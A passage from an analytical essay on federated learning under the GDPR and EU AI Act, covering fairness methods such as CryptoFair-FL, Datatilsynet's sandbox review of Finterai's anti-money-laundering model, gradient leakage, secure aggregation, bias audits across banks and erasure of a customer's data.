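They conclude that encryption balances privacy and fairness better than differential privacy does, but the two protect against different things. Encryption stops the server from reading a client's update but doesn't limit what someone can learn from the finished model, which is why it needn't reduce accuracy.

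In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) make the broader criticism that researchers tend to optimise narrow measures, such as equal performance between clients, and overlook how harm arises and whom it affects.

### Claims of legal compliance

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the PUFFLE paper and claims that its method, CryptoFair-FL, meets specific legal requirements. Each participant counts the positive and negative predictions in each group, adds noise, and encrypts the counts. The server adds up the counts without decrypting them. Several participants must then cooperate to decrypt the totals, from which they calculate the gap between groups.

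The researchers tested this on intensive care records divided among 30 simulated hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours, and the researchers compared white patients with all others. As in the chest X-ray experiments, AUC measures how well the model ranks patients.

| Method | Parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 0.231 | 0.872 |
| Each hospital corrects its own gap | 0.142 | 0.854 |
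| CryptoFair-FL | 0.031 | 0.857 |
| Fair training on pooled data | 0.018 | 0.868 |

In the second row, an experimental counterpart to the two banks, local corrections removed less than half of the overall gap. CryptoFair-FL removed most of it with almost no further loss of performance. This is a much better result than PUFFLE's on CelebA, but the tasks are too different to compare the results directly.

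Ali and colleagues' privacy guarantee is weaker than their reported ε = 0.5 suggests, because their proof covers only the noise in the counts. Their method encrypts the model updates but adds no noise to them, so the finished model could still reveal whose records it was trained on. PUFFLE's ε is ten times as large, but it is meant to cover the training too.

"Verifiable" also means only that each hospital proves its counts lie between zero and its number of records. A hospital with 1,000 patients would fail the check if it reported 1,200 positive predictions, but would pass if it reported 300 when the true number was 400.

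The legal claims are the least convincing part of the paper. The researchers say their method enables the examination for bias that Article 10 of the AI Act requires, but it measures a gap in predictions, while Article 10 concerns the data. They say Article 13 requires fairness assessments to be documented, but Meding concludes that Article 13(1) probably doesn't require a fairness measure. They also say differential privacy satisfies Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, but that article sets no value for ε.

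The researchers treat a gap below 0.05 as a pass and call this a common threshold in healthcare audits, but they give no source. The measure is questionable for this task because, if death rates really differ between the two groups, a model that predicts death equally often in both must be wrong more often in at least one. The researchers acknowledge that choosing a measure is a normative decision that stakeholders should help make.

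In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) are more careful about the law. They trained a model across ten clients to detect attacks on computer networks, and state that their results do not support a conclusion about legal compliance. In their view, the GDPR and the AI Act give reasons to want privacy, security and reliable performance together but do not specify how to achieve all three.

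They borrow the four-fifths (0.8) threshold and apply it to types of attack, dividing the lowest detection rate by the highest. The ratio fell from 0.750 without differential privacy to 0.516 at ε = 3 and 0.205 at ε = 1. Discrimination law does not protect types of attack, so the threshold has no legal meaning here. The result at ε = 1 also depends on only five examples of the rarest type, of which the model detected one.

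To protect the model from sabotage, the server in the study took the median of the clients' updates instead of the average, which could lead it to ignore clients that serve unusual groups of people. Suppose nine banks propose no change to a parameter and a tenth, which serves an unusual minority, proposes raising it by 5. The average is an increase of 0.5, but the median is zero, so the server would ignore the tenth bank's update just as it would ignore a saboteur's.

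## A federated model for Norwegian banks: who must comply, and how

Norwegian banks must monitor payments for signs of money laundering and terrorist financing. Each bank sees only a few criminal transactions, so its software has little to learn from and flags many innocent ones, which staff investigate by hand. A model trained on several banks' transactions could do better, but transactions contain personal data that banks cannot simply share. Finterai, a Norwegian start-up, wanted to solve this problem with federated learning.

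Finterai took its legal questions to a regulatory sandbox, where the Norwegian data protection authority, Datatilsynet, helps companies work out how the law applies to a new product. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR through the European Economic Area. The sandbox began in 2020 and was designed for four projects a year (Paul and Åm, 2025, *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*). Finterai joined in November 2021, and the financial regulator, Finanstilsynet (2022), announced that it would help with questions of financial law. Companies can ignore the sandbox's advice, and Datatilsynet states in *Finterai* that its conclusions are neither binding decisions nor prior approval.

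### A model that travels from bank to bank

In ordinary federated averaging, the clients train at the same time and the server averages their results. Finterai's banks would take turns instead. Škrjanc and Škrjanc (2025), in *Dobre prakse uvajanja UI sistemov*, a Slovenian report on good practice in AI, summarise the process from the authority's exit report:

1. A bank asks Finterai for a model and chooses its training settings.
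2. Finterai builds a starting model and sends it to the first bank.
3. The bank trains it on its own transactions, its customer checks and outside data such as sanctions lists.
4. The bank returns the whole model. Finterai stores it and checks it for leaked data and bias.
5. Finterai sends the model to the next bank, and the process repeats until more training brings no improvement.
6. The banks download the finished model and run it on their own transactions.

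The banks need their data in the same format for this to work. Finterai therefore offered software that converts each bank's records, including the messages banks exchange about international payments. The software runs inside the bank, so Finterai never sees the transactions.

The bias check in step 4 is difficult because a model's parameters do not show how often it wrongly flags customers from each ethnic group. To measure that, Finterai would need test records that include ethnicity, or results from the banks.

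### What the authority concluded

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. Datatilsynet concluded that the banks would always decisively influence both questions and would therefore be controllers. Finterai would monitor the models for vulnerabilities and make sure they contained no personal data, which probably made it a processor. Datatilsynet wanted to examine the legal basis and the facts more closely before ruling out a larger role for Finterai.

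Calling Finterai a processor of personal data makes sense if a model may contain personal data until someone has checked it, even though Finterai's job is to keep such data out of the models. Škrjanc and Škrjanc conclude that it is often safer to treat a model as if it contains personal data.

They also leave open whether the banks would be joint controllers, which depends on how much the banks decide together. Joint controllers must agree who handles customers' requests, but a customer can turn to any of them. Finterai's lack of access to the transactions would not rule out joint control. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held a company that ran a Facebook fan page jointly responsible for visitors' data, although the company received only anonymous statistics.

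The second finding concerned data minimisation. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to collect more information about riskier customers, so a bank with many international companies needs data that a local savings bank does not. If the joint model required every bank to record where its customers' money came from, the savings bank might have to question ordinary wage earners just to take part. Datatilsynet did not rule out a common list of required data, but advised Finterai to let banks wait to collect data until they knew they would use them.

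Letting banks leave fields blank would help, but if they fill in a field only for customers they consider risky, a model can learn that a blank means low risk. It would then partly copy the banks' existing suspicions, including any bias in them.

The authority considered the risk that someone could reconstruct personal data from a trained model to be low but hard to evaluate. It also noted that the design relied heavily on cloud services, which take expertise to secure. The project set no numerical limit on acceptable leakage, or on the number of fields whose format a bank could be asked to share before data minimisation became a concern.

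In a later sandbox project, Eika, an alliance of almost 50 local savings banks, examined whether its members could share data to fight economic crime. According to Datatilsynet, the project found "some, but limited, scope" for sharing under current rules.

### How an update can reveal a customer

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Privacy attacks in federated learning* (2024), a British government blog post that also uses banks as its example, separates attacks on the updates that clients send during training from attacks on the finished model. Keeping the data at the banks does nothing to prevent the second kind.

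A simple example shows why updates can leak data. Suppose a model predicts default from two inputs, and a bank computes a gradient from Maria's record alone. The model gave her a 30% chance of default and she did default, so the error is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. In this type of model, the gradient for each input is the error multiplied by the input's value.

| | Maria's value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Income (in 100,000 kroner) | 6 | −4.2 |
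| Late payments | 3 | −2.1 |
| Constant term | 1 | −0.7 |

Anyone who sees the gradients can divide the first two by the third and recover Maria's income and late payments exactly.

A real update combines many customers and many training steps, so the same division would give only a blend of their values. But rare characteristics can still stand out, including the unusual payments that a model for detecting money laundering is meant to find. If one input records payments to a particular country, the gradient for any weight on that input is zero unless someone in the batch has made such a payment. A change in that weight can therefore reveal that the bank has at least one such customer, and a small bank may have only one.

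Finterai's banks would return whole models instead of updates, but this offers no extra protection. Finterai knows which model it sent, so it can subtract that model from the one it gets back and see what the bank changed. The next bank in line also receives a model that the previous bank has just trained on its own customers' data.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Bürgler's *Federated Learning* lists this version among the standard protections. Here three banks use it for one parameter, keeping only the last two digits of every result.

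| | True update | Random numbers | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 5 | +40, +17 | 62 |
| Bank B | 2 | −40, +63 | 25 |
| Bank C | 8 | −17, −63 | 28 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The random numbers cancel out in the total, and each number the server sees is useless by itself. But if banks A and B work together, they can subtract their own updates from the total to find bank C's. With only two banks, each can always work out the other's update.

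Secure aggregation also requires several updates to sum, but in Finterai's relay only one bank trains at a time. Škrjanc and Škrjanc report that Finterai planned to implement it differently, partly because its use was different. The banks would need another way to hide each bank's contribution from Finterai and the next bank.

Like other encryption, secure aggregation does not limit what the finished model reveals, so the banks would still need differential privacy. But secure aggregation lets them give the model the same protection with less noise. Suppose 25 banks train at the same time and the total needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. If the server can see each update, every bank has to add that much noise to protect its own. Because the banks' noise is independent, the total then has noise with a standard deviation of √25 × 10 = 50. If the server sees only the sum, each bank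 can add noise with a standard deviation of 2, which gives the total the required √25 × 2 = 10.

This saving depends on the banks' honesty. If nine of them share their noise with the server, the noise from the other 16 amounts to only 8. The guarantee may also be weaker for customers of several banks, as it can be for a borrower with several loans. If Maria has accounts at three banks and each protects her records with ε = 1, her total ε can reach 3. Money launderers often spread payments over several banks, as do many ordinary people, but no bank can see who appears in the others' files.

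### What other regulators advise

In June 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the Spanish data protection authority jointly published *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025). It warns against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous and says controllers should assess both case by case, starting when they design the system. It acknowledges that reconstructing training data from updates is complicated and works for only a fraction of the data. A model just trained at one client is more likely to leak data than the combined model, which is a particular concern for a relay like Finterai's.

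The report recommends combining federated learning with protections such as secure aggregation and differential privacy, along with ordinary security measures. It sets no value for ε and states that it is not an official policy position of the EDPS.

Britain's ICO takes a similar view. In its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, it accepts that federated learning can support data minimisation and security, but warns that shared updates may indirectly expose personal data and suggests adding other protections. The ICO also contributed a regulator's perspective to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), part of a British-American series on the subject.

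The TechDispatch discusses the quality of the training data more than most privacy guidance does. When the data stay at their sources, nobody can compare one source with another or check the whole set. Its suggestions include giving more weight to clients whose data are statistically similar to the rest and testing whether a client's update improves the combined model.

Both methods could harm minorities. Suppose the server tests updates on 950 majority customers and 50 minority customers. An update from a bank that mainly serves the minority corrects 5 predictions for minority customers but introduces 10 errors for majority customers. The server would reject the update as poor quality because it adds more errors than it fixes, although it raises accuracy for the minority by 10 percentage points and lowers it for the majority by only about 1.

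### If the banks trained a credit model

Annex III of the AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. It does not mention money laundering, as Škrjanc and Škrjanc point out, so Finterai's original model would probably avoid the high-risk requirements. If the same banks trained a joint credit model, and the Act applied to them as it does to banks in the EU, that model would be high-risk.

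EU anti-money-laundering law prohibits banks from using personal data they process to comply with it for commercial purposes, so the banks could not reuse training data gathered only for money-laundering checks to calculate credit scores.

The table shows how clear the law is on the main questions.

| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Does the GDPR cover training inside each bank? | Yes | Settled |
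| Who is the provider under the AI Act? | The server operator or each bank, depending on the arrangement | Arguable |
| Who must examine the data for bias? | The provider | Settled |
| How can it do so without seeing all the data? | With local checks and combined counts, which can miss errors | Open |
| Does secure aggregation block the examination? | It allows combined counts but hides which bank has a problem | Technically settled; whether totals are enough is open |
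| Does sending group counts breach Article 4a? | Probably not, if the groups are large | Arguable |
| Must a bank erase a customer from its own files? | Yes, when the right to erasure applies | Settled |
| Must the banks remove the customer from the joint model? | Perhaps, if it contains that customer's personal data | Open |

Much of the uncertainty arises because the Act's rules fit a single developer that keeps all its data in one place. Bürgler argues that federated learning's technical features complicate data governance, bias mitigation and robustness under the Act.

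### Who the provider is

*Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union* (Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues, 2024) notes that the server operator controls the model while the clients control the data, so both could count as providers under the AI Act. The GDPR allows joint controllers, but the AI Act has no category for joint providers. The paper therefore interprets the Act in light of its purpose and concludes that only the server operator is the provider. The operator would then be fully responsible for data it cannot inspect.

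This reading suits a firm that designs a credit model and sells it to banks under its own name. It is less convincing for a design like Finterai's, in which the banks choose the training settings. The analysis also cites the Commission's 2021 proposal rather than the final Act, under which a company that has a system developed for its own use can be a provider. That could describe every bank in the group. In a group of ten, each bank might then be a provider of the same model and responsible for training data held mostly by the other nine.

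A bank can also become a provider later under Article 25 if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that started using Finterai's money laundering scores to assess whether people could repay their loans would probably meet the last condition.

Woisetschläger and colleagues want the server operator to impose binding terms on clients, so that they report the information the operator needs to comply. The Act supports this in part, because Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and companies that supply its components or services. Such a contract can require clients to share information and can divide the costs, but an authority would still hold the legal provider responsible.

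The terms could also change the parties' roles under the GDPR. If the server operator tells the banks in detail which data to use and how to train, it could plausibly become a controller. Woisetschläger and colleagues think the banks could then become mere processors, but joint control seems more likely because the banks use their own customers' data to improve their own lending. Either way, the more Finterai did to meet a provider's duties under the AI Act, the weaker its claim to be only a processor would become.

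### Who looks for bias when nobody sees all the data

Article 10 requires the provider to examine the training data for bias, regardless of how the data are stored. The server operator could write one testing program and have every bank run it locally. But local tests can miss problems that arise between the banks.

In the following example, 10% of customers in each group at both banks fall at least 30 days behind on payments and 4% fall at least 90 days behind, but the banks define default differently.

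| | Counts as default | Group A | Group B | Labelled as defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 90 days late | 900 | 100 | 4% of both groups |
| Bank 2 | 30 days late | 100 | 900 | 10% of both groups |
| Both banks | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.6% of A, 9.4% of B |

Each bank would find no difference between the groups in its own data. The combined data make group B look twice as likely to default, and a joint model could learn to refuse its members more often. Someone with both banks' files might soon notice that the banks define default differently. The server operator would see the gap between the groups if it collected totals, but would not know whether it came from the customers or the labels. Software that puts every bank's records into the same format would not necessarily fix this, because "default: yes" looks the same under both definitions.

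The TechDispatch recommends consistent sampling, checks on each site's data conversion, and local rebalancing until the participants' data are reasonably uniform. Shared definitions belong on that list too. No developer can fully meet the TechDispatch's broader demand to keep the final model "free of bias", because measures of bias can conflict.

Testing the finished model is easier. Each bank can run it on its own past borrowers and count, for each group, how many people the model would approve or refuse among those who repaid and those who defaulted. With two groups, that makes eight numbers per bank. Adding up each count across the banks gives the totals needed to calculate the same approval rates, error rates and precision as a test on pooled records. As with a single bank, the results leave out people the banks refused in the past.

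### Whether secure aggregation gets in the way

The banks can add up these eight numbers by secure aggregation, as they do with model updates. The server operator can then measure the overall gap from the group totals without seeing any individual bank's figures.

But it hides where the gap comes from. The earlier example of two banks with different customers showed that a large overall gap can arise even if each bank treats the groups equally. The server operator would need each bank's own figures to tell this apart from discrimination at one bank. Asking for them would give up part of the secrecy, and the operator would have to trust the banks to report honestly. Woisetschläger and colleagues describe this as a natural trade-off between privacy and data audits, and note that preventing clients from tampering with their data remains unsolved.

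The same conflict affects Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be robust. A dishonest participant could train on false records to corrupt the joint model. The TechDispatch suggests looking for unusual updates or testing each local model separately, but ordinary secure aggregation hides the individual updates the server would need for either check. The banks may therefore have to choose between hiding their updates from the server and letting it check them for tampering, or use more complex cryptography that does some of both.

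It is unclear whether totals alone would satisfy Article 10. The article does not require anyone to inspect every record personally, so a provider could argue that common definitions, local tests and combined counts are an adequate examination. An authority could reply that a provider who cannot trace a gap to its source has not taken appropriate measures to correct it.

### Whether group counts breach Article 4a

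The banks will probably rely on Article 4a of the EU AI Act to compare ethnic groups. That article forbids them to let other parties access the special category data they collect for testing.

A bank that reports refusing 70 of 250 creditworthy applicants from an ethnic group has probably not transmitted anyone's ethnicity, because a group count is not personal data if nobody can connect it to an individual. But a count for a small group can be personal data. If a bank has only one Sami applicant, a count of one refusal reveals the decision on that person.

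Secure aggregation helps here because the server sees only the total for all the banks. But the operator must not request overlapping totals, since the difference between a total for ten banks and a total for nine of them is the tenth bank's count. The banks could prevent this by fixing the set of participants, refusing to release small totals and adding noise. Even with these precautions, a strict court might object, as it might to sending encrypted ethnicity data.

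Model updates are a greater risk than counts because an update can contain millions of numbers, while the counts are only a handful. Methods such as PUFFLE use each customer's group to calculate the updates that narrow the gap between groups. If the groups are ethnic and the updates leak information about them, a bank may reveal a customer's ethnicity to the server.

If the server operator is the only provider, it must look for bias but has none of the customers' data. The banks are then deployers, and Article 4a does not oblige deployers to test for bias, so a bank could refuse to take part in testing unless its contract required it to.

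### Erasing one customer

Suppose Maria closes her account and asks her bank to erase her data. If the right to erasure applies, the bank must delete her data from its files, except records that other laws require it to keep. Whether it must also remove her influence from the joint model depends first on whether the model passes the test for anonymity.

If the model fails that test, the banks would have to go back to the last model from before Maria's bank first used her data and repeat the training from there, with every bank's help, to remove her influence exactly. Subtracting the updates that used her record would not be enough, because every later update started from a model that her record had already changed.

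Bürgler explains that common methods for making a model forget need the training data or a history of each client's contributions, which federated systems by design do not provide. Research on federated learning has therefore focused on removing whole clients. Erasing Maria this way would be disproportionate, because it would also remove what the model had learned from her bank's other 60,000 customers.

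Finterai's relay is a partial exception, because it stores each model that a bank returns. Suppose ten banks each train the model five times, for 50 steps in total. If Maria's bank was last in line, Finterai could restart from the model saved after step 9 and repeat 41 steps. If her bank was first, it would have to repeat all 50. Keeping the saved models makes erasure easier, but they may contain personal data themselves, which leaves more copies to protect and eventually erase.

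Bürgler considers retraining for individual requests commercially unviable and prefers filters that block certain outputs. A filter can stop a chatbot from repeating Maria's address, but it is of little use for a credit model, which uses what it learned from her data to score other people and may never produce an output about her.

The banks could instead collect erasure requests and leave those customers out of the next scheduled training. The GDPR normally gives a controller one month to respond to a request and allows two more for complex cases, so retraining every three months might be defensible, though it is unsettled whether a court would accept that delay. The banks would also have to stop using the old model and delete their copies of it. If the model counted as personal data, Maria's bank would have to inform the others of the erasure unless that was impossible or took disproportionate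 effort.
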